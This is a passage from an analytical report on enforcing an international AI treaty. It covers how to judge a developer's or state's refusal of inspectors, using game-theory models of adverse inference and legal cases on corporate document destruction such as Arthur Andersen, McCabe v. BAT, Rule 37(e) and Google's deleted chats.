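An AI developer or its government could have at least seven innocent reasons to obstruct inspectors. The best sign of sincerity is usually that the party accepts, or better still proposes, an inspection that removes the risk it complains about. For Zenda and Ruritania, the signs might be these:

| Motive for refusing | What would suggest it is sincere | What would make it doubtful |
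|---|---|---|
| Fear that someone will steal the weights | Zenda offers to run the inspectors' tests on its own secured machines | Hundreds of contractors can already copy the weights |
| Trade secrets | Zenda marks particular passages and lets an independent expert read them | It withholds the whole training log, or has shown it to investors |
| Users' privacy | Zenda offers a supervised search of the output log for grid attacks, with names removed | It cites privacy to withhold electricity records |
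| Military secrets | Ruritania opens the civilian machines and lets a jointly trusted panel test the model | The defence ministry began using the model only after inspectors asked for it |
| Fear that inspectors work for a rival | Ruritania objects to particular inspectors and accepts replacements | It rejects every team |
| Embarrassment over unrelated faults | Zenda agrees to a test if inspectors promise to report only on the red line | It still refuses after they promise |
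| A wish to appear more capable | Zenda tells the inspectorate in confidence how weak the model is | Its computing records suggest that its boasts are true |

None of these signs is conclusive. For example, Zenda might have careless security and still sincerely fear theft. But each sign gives a tribunal something to check besides the party's word.

The technology for a safe test may also not be good enough yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that could run only code both sides had approved, without showing either side the other's secrets. Inspectors could use one to test Zenda's model without receiving the weights. However, Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Ruritania could therefore refuse such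 a test in good faith, but it should suggest another arrangement, such as a test on isolated machines that never leave Zenda's building.

Answering even modest requests can reveal secrets. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that a series of summary reports on computing use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could also store the data and learn more from them later with better AI. Ruritania might therefore worry about sharing information that looks harmless, much as Iran fears that inspectors will help its enemies choose targets.

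Daley proposes that inspections have "filterability", meaning that inspectors can separate evidence of compliance from everything else and the inspected party can check what they collected, kept and disclosed. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. If inspectors offered Ruritania these controls, it could still object, but it should say what it thinks would leak. A government is much more credible when it names a specific leak and accepts a fix than when it answers every proposal with "national security".

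Embarrassment is harder to test, because a party may not be able to explain it without revealing what embarrasses it. Iraq's fear of compensation claims gave it a reason to hide the air force paper whether or not it still had chemical weapons. Zenda might refuse to hand over a training log that shows it faked a safety test for an ordinary product. Having an independent expert read the log privately, as suggested earlier for Ruritania's blacked-out log, could help. The tribunal would have to limit what others could do with the log, because inspectors cannot credibly promise confidentiality if a regulator can demand their notes.

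Managed access works worst for a party that wants to appear more capable than it is. Suppose Zenda has told investors and Ruritania's generals that its model could shut down a foreign power grid, but the model fails at simple hacking tasks. A test that reported only a pass or a fail would protect the weights but reveal that the claim was false. Zenda would have the same reason to refuse that test as to refuse a full inspection, so its refusal would look much like a guilty developer's. The next section covers formal models of deliberate ambiguity, including when such a bluff is worth the risk.

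Zenda could let the inspectorate test the model in confidence, but the result could clear Ruritania only if the accusers eventually learned it. If Saddam was bluffing, he had the same problem, because a report that convinced the Security Council he had no weapons would also have convinced Iran.

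## How strong should the inference be when parties plan around it?

To work out how much a refusal proves, a tribunal needs to know how often guilty and innocent parties refuse. Those rates depend partly on how the tribunal treats refusals. If every party to the treaty knows that a refusal will count heavily against it, some that would have refused will let the inspectors in, which changes how much the remaining refusals prove.

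Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what people expect others to choose, can help find an inference that stays correct once everyone expects it. In such an outcome, called an equilibrium, no party could do better by changing its own behaviour, and the tribunal's beliefs match what the parties do.

### Treating silence as the worst case

Suppose ten developers have models rated for danger from 1 to 10, one at each rating. Each can prove its rating at no cost, and everyone knows that each has its test results. If the tribunal assumed that a silent developer was average, at 5.5, those rated 1 to 5 would do better to publish their results. The remaining developers would then average 8, so those rated 6 and 7 would publish too. This continues until every developer except the one rated 10 has a reason to publish, so the tribunal can safely treat silence as the worst case.

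Economists call this process unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed it in separate papers in 1981, mainly for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. Unravelling is the best theoretical argument for a strong adverse inference, since the tribunal does not need to know any refusal rates. But it assumes that disclosure would be little burden to the silent party and that this party certainly has the evidence. Ruritania could say that showing the weights would be very burdensome, and Zenda says its checkpoints no longer exist.

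In 1985, the accounting scholar Ronald Dye studied what happens when the evidence may not exist. Suppose there are now twenty developers, two at each rating, and one of each pair has innocently lost its test results. The developers rated 7 to 10 that still have their results can stay silent, because nobody can tell them apart from those that lost theirs. The 14 silent developers have an average rating of 6.4, so a tribunal that assumed the worst would be badly wrong about most of them. If only one developer in ten had lost its results, the average would rise to 8.1. The inference from silence therefore gets stronger as innocent losses get rarer.

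### An example with secrets to protect

Grossman and Milgrom's other condition fails when innocent parties have something to lose from an inspection. In an invented example, a party loses 100 units in fines and lost trade if a breach is proven. Inspection detects a breach 80% of the time, so a guilty party expects to lose 80 if it lets inspectors in. One party in five is guilty. For 90% of innocent parties, an inspection exposes secrets worth 20. For the other 10%, perhaps because their armed forces use the model, the secrets are worth 120. For simplicity, guilty parties have no secrets besides the breach.

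The tribunal punishes refusal in proportion to its belief in guilt, so if it thinks a refusing party is 60% likely to be guilty, the party loses 60. Suppose that out of 100 parties, the 20 guilty ones and the eight innocent ones with valuable secrets refuse. Then 20 of the 28 refusing parties are guilty, so the tribunal thinks each is 71% likely to be guilty, and each loses 71.

When refusing means losing 71, no party can do better by switching its choice. The guilty parties refuse because they would lose 80 if inspected, and eight innocent parties refuse because they would lose 120. The other 72 innocent parties accept inspection because they lose only 20 that way. The tribunal's belief is also correct, because refusal is ten times as common among guilty parties as among innocent ones.

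This is still a poor outcome. All the guilty parties avoid inspection, and the tribunal never learns which of the 28 are guilty. Eight innocent parties each lose 71 for a breach they did not commit.

### Punishing refusal or making inspection safer

One remedy is a fixed fine of 90 for refusing, whatever the tribunal believes. A guilty party now does better to accept the inspection, where it expects to lose 80. The eight innocent parties with valuable secrets still refuse, because the fine is less than the 120 they would lose by accepting. Only innocent parties refuse, so a tribunal that inferred guilt from a refusal would always be wrong.

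More generally, once a guilty party expects to lose more by refusing than by being inspected, refusal stops being evidence of guilt. It doesn't necessarily prove innocence, because guilty parties can have valuable secrets too. If two of the 20 guilty parties also had secrets worth 120, they would refuse along with the eight innocent ones. Two of the ten refusing parties would then be guilty, so the probability of guilt would still be the 20% that the tribunal started with.

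The other remedy is managed access. Suppose it reduces the loss from exposing the most valuable secrets from 120 to 60, and the tribunal goes back to punishing refusal in proportion to its belief that the refusing party is guilty. The penalty for refusal is 71, so the eight innocent parties accept. Only guilty parties still refuse, so refusal now proves guilt. The penalty rises to 100, and the guilty parties accept as well. This is unravelling again, made possible by the smaller loss from disclosure under managed access.

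| Rule | Who refuses, out of 100 parties | Probability of guilt after a refusal | Average loss of a guilty party | Loss of an innocent party with valuable secrets | Breaches that inspectors prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in proportion to belief | 20 guilty, 8 innocent | 71% | 71 | 71 | 0 |
| Fixed fine of 90 | 8 innocent | 0% | 80 | 90 | 16 |
| Managed access, with a penalty in proportion to belief | Nobody | No refusals to judge | 80 | 60 | 16 |

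The fine and managed access catch the same number of guilty parties, but the fine is worse for the eight innocent ones. It takes 90 from each of them, more than they lost before, although the tribunal can work out that they did nothing worse than refuse. Managed access reduces their loss to 60 without punishing anyone on suspicion.

If a treaty does use a fine, it should be only slightly above 80. Any fine between 80 and 120 gets the guilty parties to accept, so raising it within that range only takes more from the innocent. A fine above 120 would make everyone accept, but the eight would then lose secrets worth 120. Matching the fine to the penalty for the breach, as anti-doping rules do with bans, would set it at 100, which is higher than necessary in this example.

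The fine also does little to deter breaches by parties with valuable secrets. *Timely inspection and deterrence* says that inspections deter a violation if the party can expect to gain less from it than from behaving legally. Deterrence therefore depends on how much more a guilty party loses than an innocent one. A party with secrets worth 120 will refuse access whether or not it trains a prohibited model. It loses 71 under the proportional penalty and 90 under the fine, and obeying the treaty saves it nothing in either case. With managed access, it loses 60 if it is innocent and at least 80 if it is guilty.

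The safeguards in managed access may make the test less accurate. If they cut the detection rate to 50%, inspectors would miss ten of the 20 guilty parties instead of four.

It may also fail if violations are rare. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on the mathematics of inspections, notes that inspected parties obey the rules in the vast majority of cases. Suppose only one party in fifty is guilty, and the guilty parties refuse along with the innocent parties with the most to hide. The tribunal would then put the chance that a refusing party is guilty at only 17%. The penalty of 17 is less than the 20 that an inspection costs everyone else, so everyone refuses and the penalty falls to 2. The tribunal's inference would still be correct, but nobody would admit inspectors. Managed access wouldn't necessarily change this, because 2 is also less than 60.

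Combining managed access with a fine of just over 80 avoids the problem. Accepting is then the cheapest choice for every party, however many others refuse and however rare violations are, so nobody has to pay the fine.

### Announcing the rule in advance

A fixed fine for refusing access works only if the parties believe that the tribunal will collect it, and the tribunal might find that hard to do. If only innocent parties refuse, the judges will be tempted to waive the fine, and once parties expect that, guilty ones will start refusing again.

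Inspection games, which mathematicians began to study for arms control in the 1960s, show why it can help to make a commitment in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes an early one by Melvin Dresher, in which an inspector has fewer visits than there are periods to cover. The other party can count the visits and wants to commit one violation without being caught.

The simplest version has two periods and one visit. Suppose the party gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 if caught. If the inspector always came in the first period, the party would wait and violate in the second. The inspector should therefore come in the first period with probability 1/3 and otherwise in the second. A party that violates immediately then goes undetected two times out of three, for an expected gain of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. A party that waits, and violates only if the visit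 has already happened, also has an expected gain of 1/3.

Michael Maschler added in 1966 that the inspector does better by announcing these odds and committing to them, for example with a roulette wheel that both sides can check. The inspector visits no more often than before, but the party obeys for as long as a visit remains, because it gains nothing by violating now instead of waiting. If that were not enough to make it obey, the inspector could announce very slightly higher odds, which would make obeying better than violating. Once the visits run out, the party violates, so a treaty should not let parties know that they have had their last inspection.

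The same reasoning favours writing the penalty for refusal into the treaty. A tribunal that decides each case on its evidence can't credibly threaten to fine a party it believes innocent, but it can enforce a rule the parties accepted beforehand. Once it has imposed the fine, it should infer little or nothing from the refusal about the underlying breach.

### When the refusal is a bluff

The discussion so far has assumed that innocent parties refuse access only to protect secrets. A party may also refuse because an inspection would reveal its weakness, which is one explanation of Iraq's conduct. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models this kind of bluff.

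In their game, a small power decides whether to try to build advanced weapons, an expensive project that may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who cost very little and never make mistakes. Finally, a big power decides whether to attack. The small power does not know whether the big power is a dove, which never attacks, a hawk, which is determined to attack, or an opportunist, which wants to attack only if the small power is unarmed. The big power is also unsure about the small power, because there is a small chance that it is "crazy" and might share its weapons with terrorists.

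If opportunists always learn whether the small power has weapons, it will certainly try to arm, because they would attack if they knew it was unarmed. If it never admits inspectors, some opportunists won't attack in case it is armed. Their doubt protects the country even when it is unarmed, so it has less reason to build weapons. When the weapons are costly enough, a normal small power sometimes doesn't try to build them.

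A country that does have the weapons could show them to inspectors to scare off opportunists. But the big power might decide that only a crazy country would do that, and might attack it. Armed and unarmed countries therefore both refuse inspections, so unravelling never starts.

Whether the bluff is worth the risk depends on the likely opponent. Ambiguity helps an unarmed country against opportunists who would attack only a target they knew to be weak. It does nothing against hawks, and it hurts a country that is armed, because the more aggressive opportunists may attack it by mistake. Ambiguity is the better choice if the country is likely to be unarmed and most opportunists are cautious.

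The big power can benefit from ambiguity too. If the weapons are expensive enough, ambiguity reduces arming so much that Baliga and Sjöström find every kind of big power better off without inspections. If the weapons are cheaper, some opportunists prefer inspections, because they would otherwise attack armed countries by mistake. But demanding inspections can backfire, because in one equilibrium the small power is then certain to try to arm. If the weapons are so expensive that the small power would not build them even if it could not hide whether it had them, the usual argument for inspections holds.

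The meaning of a refusal also varies between equilibria. When no country admits inspectors, refusing reveals nothing. In another equilibrium, armed countries admit inspectors to deter an attack and unarmed countries refuse, so a refusal shows that a country has no weapons.

If Ruritania relied on Zenda's false boast about shutting down foreign power grids to deter its neighbours, a compulsory inspection would expose the bluff and might persuade Ruritania to develop that capability. In the theoretical model, this is a serious possibility only if the neighbours would take advantage of Ruritania's weakness. The model also leaves out any promise by the small power to stay unarmed, which matters because a treaty with a large penalty for training the prohibited AI system would make developing the capability less attractive.

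### Records that nobody creates

Penalties for losing records work much like fines for refusing access. If a guilty developer is worse off losing a training log than handing it over, it will keep the log, and most of the remaining losses will be accidents. But a developer can also choose never to create the record, an option it does not have with inspectors.

Sanchirico (2004), in *Evidence Tampering*, points out that the surest way to keep a document out of an opponent's hands is not to write it. Innocent developers may also avoid creating records. Suppose a treaty imposes a penalty of 90 for any missing record, and Zenda expects to lose one record in twenty by accident. Each record it creates then carries an expected penalty of 4.5. Zenda will stop creating records worth less to it than that, so the treaty will reduce the evidence available to inspectors.

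A harsh rule on lost records may preserve evidence of what a model could do but discourage developers from recording why they built it. Developers save checkpoints partly to avoid losing weeks of training to a hardware failure, so they would take a large risk by saving none. A memo explaining why a developer wants a model to understand electricity substations is much easier to do without, because staff can discuss the reasons in a meeting. A treaty can reduce this problem by requiring developers to create particular records, so that a missing record counts against them whether they deleted it or never made it.

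American law mostly punishes the destruction of documents when a lawsuit has begun or is about to begin. Critics say this only encourages companies to destroy them earlier. Sanchirico replies that early destruction is less useful than it looks, because a company can't yet tell which documents will matter.

He illustrates the point with a court that accepts ten kinds of evidence and needs five of them to find a company liable. If the wrongdoing leaves seven kinds behind, the company has to destroy three to avoid liability. If the court accepted only one kind, the company could concentrate on destroying that.

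This defence applies much less well to a developer that deliberately trains a prohibited model than to a manufacturer that does not know which of its products will injure someone. The developer knows from the first day that its checkpoints and training data could prove the breach. There is therefore more reason to protect records before a dispute begins under an AI treaty than in ordinary civil law. Letting inspectors use many kinds of evidence would also help, because a developer could not then escape by getting rid of one kind.

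How severe the penalties for tampering should be depends on their purpose. Sanchirico thinks scholars have judged the rules on tampering too much by whether courts discover the truth, and too little by how the rules affect behaviour before any dispute. If the purpose is to discover the truth, enforcement should be strict if it is worthwhile at all, because each increase does more good than the last. Moderate enforcement may be enough to deter the original wrongdoing, because it deters mainly by making things worse for wrongdoers who still tamper, and fewer of them do so as enforcement gets stricter.

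### What the models leave out

In the worked example, a guilty party can only accept the inspection or refuse it. In practice it might accept and then hide the prohibited capability or alter the training log. In *Detection Avoidance*, Sanchirico criticises the theory of law enforcement for largely ignoring what offenders do to avoid getting caught. Some inspection games do allow for it. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) treat an inspection as an extension of a statistical test in which the inspected party can manipulate the data. If evidence is easy to alter, a fine for refusal may lead guilty parties to accept inspection without catching many more of them.

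The example also assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent party by mistake. A test that wrongly found one in ten innocent parties in breach would add 10 to an innocent party's expected loss from accepting an inspection. The example also ignores timing. *Timely inspection and deterrence* considers agreements that work only if inspectors discover a violation within a critical period. If Zenda could copy a prohibited model to another country within a day, an inspection that found it a month later would provide good evidence of the breach but would be too late to keep the model from spreading.

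Each party in these models is a single decision-maker who knows whether it is guilty. Iraq's officials often did not know what their colleagues were hiding, and Ruritania's government may not know what Zenda trained. A government that refuses inspectors because it fears what they might find therefore fits neither the guilty nor the innocent party in the example.

The largest practical difficulty is that a tribunal would not know the numbers. If inspections detected 95% of breaches instead of 80%, a guilty party would expect to lose 95 from an inspection and would rather pay a fine of 90. All the guilty parties would refuse again, and the probability of guilt after a refusal would rise from 0% to 71%. A tribunal could therefore draw the wrong conclusion because it was slightly mistaken about how accurate inspections are. It can reduce that risk by looking at what inspectors found when parties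 that first refused later let them in.

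## What did corporate document destruction change in the law?

Companies routinely delete old files to save storage and protect confidential information. Many follow a retention schedule, which sets in advance how long to keep each kind of record. The schedule gives a company an innocent explanation when a document is missing. Scandals in the United States and Australia in 2001 and 2002 forced judges and legislators to decide when to stop accepting that explanation.

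### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron was a Texas energy company with aggressive accounting practices. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had a client file policy that required staff to keep the final papers supporting an audit, generally for six years, and to destroy drafts by the time the work ended. Baird and Picker (2002) reprint the policy for law students in *Enron*.

The policy was unclear about when destruction had to stop. Its summary banned destruction in cases of "threatened litigation", but a later section applied the ban only once the firm had been "advised of litigation or subpoenas". Another passage barred staff from altering or deleting files in cases such as investigations by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator.

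The SEC opened an informal investigation of Enron in August 2001. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Arthur Andersen Llp v. United States* (2005) describes what Andersen did next:

- On 9 October, an in-house lawyer, Nancy Temple, noted that "some SEC investigation" was "highly probable".
- On 10 October, a partner, Michael Odom, urged 89 employees at a training meeting to follow the retention policy. If they destroyed a document under the policy and somebody sued the next day, he said, "that's great".
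- On 12 October, Temple suggested that Odom remind the Enron team of the policy.
- On 19 October, Andersen received a copy of a letter in which the SEC asked Enron for documents.
- On 23 October, David Duncan, who led the Enron team, told its members to comply with the policy.

According to the Department of Justice's brief for the prosecution, *Arthur Anderson LLP v. United States*, the team had largely ignored the policy until then. Its members now shredded papers on site, sent more to the main office for bulk shredding, and deleted tens of thousands of e-mails and other files, at least three times the usual number. They stopped on 9 November, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena, when Duncan's assistant sent an e-mail headed "Stop the Shredding".

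Andersen disclosed the destruction in January 2002 and fired Duncan. In June a jury convicted the firm of corruptly persuading its employees to withhold documents from an official proceeding. Andersen stopped auditing public companies in August, and in October the judge fined it $500,000 and put it on probation for five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White-Collar Prosecutions May Face Higher Hurdle*. The firm had once employed 28,000 people. LawFuel's *Did Arthur Andersen take a bad rap for tossing documents* reports that it had about 200 by the time the Supreme Court heard its appeal in 2005.

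### Why the Supreme Court reversed the conviction

The Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction on 31 May 2005 because the trial judge had misdescribed the offence to the jury. The statute, 18 U.S.C. 1512(b), applied to anyone who "knowingly" and "corruptly" persuaded another person to withhold or destroy documents. The Court held that this covered only people who knew they were doing wrong. The judge had told the jurors they could convict Andersen even if it honestly believed its conduct was lawful. She had also let them convict if Andersen merely meant to "impede" the government's fact-finding, which an innocent person might do by withholding information.

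The jurors also did not have to connect the shredding with any particular proceeding. The statute did not require a proceeding to have begun, but the Court said the person urging others to shred must at least have had one in mind.

The Court held that a manager ordinarily does nothing wrong by telling staff to follow a valid retention policy, even if the policy is partly meant to keep information from the government. That protects routine deletion, but the Court did not find that Andersen's shredding was routine. The New York Times reported that legal experts thought the ruling left open whether the firm had acted with criminal intent. Prosecutors decided not to try Andersen again, and Duncan, who had pleaded guilty to obstruction, later withdrew his plea.

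The evidence against Andersen was strong, even if the jury instructions were flawed. The firm had only recently decided to enforce its old retention policy, and its own lawyer expected an investigation. Margulis and Kaufman (2005) advise companies to follow their retention policies regularly, not only when a problem arises. A company that does so can at least show that it would have deleted the same files anyway.

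The shredding was weaker evidence of what the documents contained. According to the prosecution, Duncan worried that "extraneous material" in the files could hurt Andersen in civil lawsuits as well as in the SEC investigation. Such material could have been proof of fraud, or careless notes that a hostile lawyer could make look like fraud. The jury did not have to decide which, because the alleged crime was destroying the documents.

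### The offence that Congress created in 2002

SEC Actions' *SOX, the Destruction of Evidence And Dr. Seuss* explains that the law used against Andersen punished people who persuaded others to shred documents but not people who shredded them themselves. Congress closed that gap with two new provisions in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, long before the Supreme Court ruled in Andersen's case.

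Section 1519 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly destroy or falsify a record to obstruct an investigation or any other matter within a federal department's jurisdiction. No proceeding has to be pending, because the offence also covers destruction "in relation to or contemplation of" such a matter. The maximum sentence is 20 years, twice the maximum under the provision used against Arthur Andersen. Section 1512(c) makes it a crime to corruptly destroy a document to keep it out of an official proceeding.

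Section 1519 covers any "record, document, or tangible object". Prosecutors used it to convict John Yates, who had a crew member throw undersized fish overboard after a federal officer found them on his boat. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction five to four in 2015. Justice Ginsburg, writing for four of the five, said that a tangible object must be "used to record or preserve information", as SCOTUSblog's *Yates v. United States* reports. According to the ABA Journal's *Is a fish a 'tangible object'?*, Justice Alito, who cast the deciding vote, thought the phrase meant something similar to records or documents.

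*Yates* would make little difference to a developer that wiped its checkpoints, since a disk of model weights clearly preserves information. Smashing processors to hide how many a developer owned would be a harder case. Processors mainly compute rather than store records, so they might fall outside the statute, as the fish in *Yates* did.

### Rolah McCabe and British American Tobacco

Rolah McCabe was dying of lung cancer when she sued British American Tobacco's Australian company in Victoria in 2001. Her lawyers received 844 documents, 788 of which were advertisements, according to the Center for Public Integrity. An earlier claimant, Mrs Cremona, had received 11,600. McCabe's lawyers said the company had destroyed thousands of documents after the Cremona case ended.

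The company had stopped destroying documents while lawsuits were in progress. Tobacco in Australia reports that the company faced at least one Australian lawsuit over smoking-related disease at all times from November 1990 to March 1998, and that it imposed "hold orders" (now usually called legal holds) to preserve documents. But a tobacco company could expect more lawsuits even when none were pending.

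In March 2002, Justice Geoffrey Eames found that the company had meant to deny future claimants a fair trial. He said its policy let it destroy damaging documents "under the cover of an apparently innocent housekeeping arrangement", as the Irish Times' *Lawyers accuse tobacco giant of conspiracy* reports. He struck out its defence, so McCabe won without having to prove negligence, and a jury awarded her A$700,000.

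McCabe died that October, and in December the Court of Appeal overturned the decision. It agreed that the company had breached its duty to disclose documents, but not that the harm to McCabe's case justified striking out the defence, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *British American Tobacco Australia Services Ltd v. Cowell* (2002). The court also held that a court should act against a party for destroying documents before a lawsuit began only if the destruction amounted to contempt of court or an attempt to pervert the course of justice. The case continued until the parties settled confidentially in March 2011.

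Both courts had a reasonable concern. A company that may destroy any document between lawsuits can wait for one claimant to give up and then shred the evidence that the next would need. But a tobacco company could never safely throw anything away if it had to keep everything that any future claimant might want. Striking out the defence was also drastic, because it decided the whole case for McCabe, including points on which the missing documents might not have helped her.

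Victoria's attorney general commissioned a review from Sallmann, published as *Document Destruction and Civil Litigation in Victoria*. In 2006 the state made document destruction a specific offence, punishable by up to five years in prison. A person commits it by destroying or concealing a document to keep it out of evidence, knowing that it is reasonably likely to be needed in a legal proceeding, even one that has not begun. A company can also be guilty if its culture encouraged the destruction.

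A second Victorian law of 2006 applies to civil cases. If a document is unavailable and this is likely to make the case unfair, the judge can draw an adverse inference, presume a disputed fact or strike out a defence. The judge must consider how the document became unavailable, but does not have to find that anyone committed a crime. A claimant in McCabe's position could therefore get help even if prosecutors could not prove the company's intent.

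### How Rule 37(e) works

American federal courts have a more structured test for lost electronic records in civil cases. It is Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as amended in December 2015. The e-Discovery Team website reproduces the rule with the drafting committee's explanation. A judge has to work through these steps:

1. **Duty to preserve.** The party must have had a duty to keep the information because litigation had started or was reasonably foreseeable. If it deleted the information before then, the rule does not apply.
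2. **Reasonable steps.** The party must have lost the information because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it. The committee did not expect perfection, and it gave floods and cyberattacks as examples of losses that may be nobody's fault.
3. **Replacement.** The information must be truly lost. If the other side can get it from a backup or another person, the judge should take no further measures.
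4. **Prejudice.** If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure that harm. For example, the judge could bar a piece of evidence that the lost records might have contradicted.
5. **Intent to deprive.** Only if the party meant to keep the information from being used in the litigation may the judge presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the whole case against that party.

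A judge who finds intent does not have to find prejudice separately, because someone who destroys evidence on purpose probably thinks it would help the other side. The judge may still choose a milder remedy, and should if the lost information was unimportant.

The rule covers only electronic information, which includes nearly all of developers' training records. If an engineer shredded a paper notebook, the judge would apply older law, which varies between courts.

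### Why carelessness is no longer enough

Before 2015, federal courts disagreed about whether losing records through carelessness could justify an adverse inference. Courts in at least four regions had said it could, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015). The best-known decision was *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge* (2002), in which a company failed to produce e-mails from its backup tapes in time for trial. The appeals court in New York held that a "culpable state of mind" was enough for an adverse inference and that negligence counted as one. It reasoned that a party should bear the risk of its own negligence.

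The 2015 committee rejected that approach. Careless people lose helpful records as easily as harmful ones, so carelessness alone does not suggest what a lost record contained. Allman (2020) opens with the view that the amendment's biggest change was replacing the "culpable state of mind" requirement with "intent to deprive."

The earlier rule was better at discouraging carelessness, which Nance wants rules on missing evidence to do. But it did so by letting juries find facts that the loss of evidence did not make more likely. A fine or an order to pay costs would discourage carelessness without distorting the jury's findings.

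The committee's reasoning works well when a judge knows why the records disappeared, but less well when the judge is unsure. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of guilty and innocent developers alike lose their checkpoints through carelessness, and that another 30% of guilty developers and 2% of innocent ones delete them on purpose. Suppose also that a particular developer has a 20% probability of being guilty before the judge considers the missing checkpoints. That probability stays at 20% if the judge knows the loss was careless, rises to 79% if the judge knows it was deliberate, and rises to 45% if the judge knows only that the checkpoints are gone.

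Rule 37(e) would forbid an adverse inference in the last case because nobody has proved intent, even though the loss has more than doubled the probability of guilt. The harm to the accuser is limited, because a judge can infer intent from circumstances such as timing and broken promises, and a 45% probability of guilt would not be enough to win a civil case anyway. But that probability could matter in combination with other evidence, and the rule makes it harder to use.

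Judges can also get around the restriction by letting both sides tell the jury about the loss, which does not require a finding of intent. The judge cannot tell jurors that they may infer the missing information was unfavourable, but jurors may well infer this themselves. This is another reason the rule would suit a tribunal of judges better, since they have to give reasons for their findings.

### Google's deleted chats

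Three American judges had to decide how to respond to Google's deletion of internal chats. The company's chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned on a setting to save them. When lawsuits began, Google told the employees concerned to save relevant chats but left the automatic deletion running. In February 2023 it began automatically saving chats for employees under a legal hold, which suggests that it could have done so earlier.

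Epic Games, which makes the video game *Fortnite*, sued Google in August 2020 over Google's app store. Judge James Donato held a hearing on the missing chats and in March 2023 found that Google had intended to keep them out of the litigation. This finding allowed him to use the most severe measures, including ruling for Epic without a trial. He instead told the jury that it *could* infer that the lost chats would have been unfavourable to Google. In December 2023 the jury found for Epic.

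The federal government brought two other antitrust cases against Google, and judges decided both without juries. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. He criticised Google for not keeping chats and warned that it might not escape punishment next time, but he imposed no sanction because a sanction would not have changed his conclusions. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the market for online advertising technology. She said Google's conduct might well deserve sanctions, but she did not need an adverse inference because the other evidence was enough.

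| Case | Who decided the facts | Response to the missing chats | Result for Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Epic v. Google* | Jury | The jury could infer that they were unfavourable | Lost |
| Search case | Judge Mehta | No sanction | Lost on most of the main claims |
| Advertising technology case | Judge Brinkema | No adverse inference, and no decision on other sanctions | Lost on most of the main claims |

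The judges' responses differed but did not conflict, because Rule 37(e) permits severe measures without requiring them. Judge Donato had to tell a jury how to treat the missing evidence, whereas Judges Mehta and Brinkema could ask themselves whether an inference would change the result. The arbitrators whom Greenberg and Lautenschlager studied usually avoided adverse inferences for the same reason.

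Both judges also rejected part of the government's case. Those claims depended largely on how to define certain markets and how much of them Google controlled. Employees' chats were unlikely to settle either point, so an inference from the missing chats would probably have made little difference.

Still, if a court treats an inference as unnecessary and imposes no other penalty, a company that loses on the surviving evidence is not punished for deleting the rest. More thorough deletion may leave too little evidence to rule against the company at all. A separate penalty for the deletion would avoid this problem, and the European Commission can impose one.

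### Deleting messages during an inspection

In March 2023, Commission officials inspected the offices of International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF) because they suspected a cartel in the fragrance industry. A senior employee who knew about the inspection deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. In June 2024, the Commission fined IFF €15.9 million for obstruction.

The fine was about 0.15% of IFF's worldwide turnover, and the legal maximum was 1%. The Commission had halved the fine because IFF cooperated after officials discovered the deletion. The reduction gives companies a reason to help repair the damage even when an employee caused it deliberately.

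The Commission did not need to establish that IFF had joined a cartel in order to fine it, and the fine did not decide that question. An adverse inference about the messages would have been reasonable, because the employee deleted them deliberately while inspectors were looking for evidence. But it would have covered only one employee's dealings with one competitor, not the whole industry.

### When does a retention policy stop being an excuse?

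These laws set different starting points, but none lets a party keep destroying evidence until a lawsuit arrives:

| Law | When destruction becomes risky | State of mind required | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1512(b), as read in 2005 | When a person has a particular official proceeding in mind | Awareness of wrongdoing | Up to 10 years in prison |
| Section 1519 | When a person contemplates a federal investigation or similar matter | Intent to obstruct it | Up to 20 years in prison |
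| Victoria's 2006 offence | When a person knows that a proceeding is reasonably likely to need the document | Intent to keep it out of evidence | Up to 5 years in prison |
| Rule 37(e), milder measures | When litigation is reasonably foreseeable | None beyond a failure to take reasonable steps | Measures to cure the harm |
| Rule 37(e), severe measures | When litigation is reasonably foreseeable | Intent to deprive the other side | Adverse inference, presumption or loss of the case |

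Under a test like Rule 37(e)'s, Zenda's retention schedule would protect it only until a dispute over the spring training run was foreseeable, which could be well before the inspectors wrote in July. If Zenda's lawyers had warned in April that the treaty's other parties were asking about its electricity use, Zenda should have suspended the schedule then. If it carelessly let the schedule run in May, the tribunal could order it to hand over substitute records or pay for extra tests. To draw an adverse inference, the tribunal would need evidence that Zenda let the deletion continue so that inspectors couldn't get the checkpoints.

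The test works less well if the treaty allows inspections at any time. Zenda could then foresee an inspection every day, just as British American Tobacco could always foresee another lawsuit, and it would have to either keep everything or guess what inspectors might want. A treaty can avoid this by specifying which records developers must keep and for how long, so that Zenda's duty doesn't depend on what its lawyers expected in April.

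## When is the loss of AI training records routine, and when is it suspicious?

Zenda says it overwrote its checkpoints to free storage. Many honest developers could say the same, because they save checkpoints mainly to recover from breakdowns and have little use for old ones. But a shortage of storage cannot excuse the loss of every record, because some useful records take up almost no space.

### What a training run leaves behind

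Training adjusts a model's weights in a long series of small steps. The optimiser, the part of the software that calculates each adjustment, keeps its own figures for every weight. To resume training exactly where it stopped, a developer has to save those figures along with the weights.

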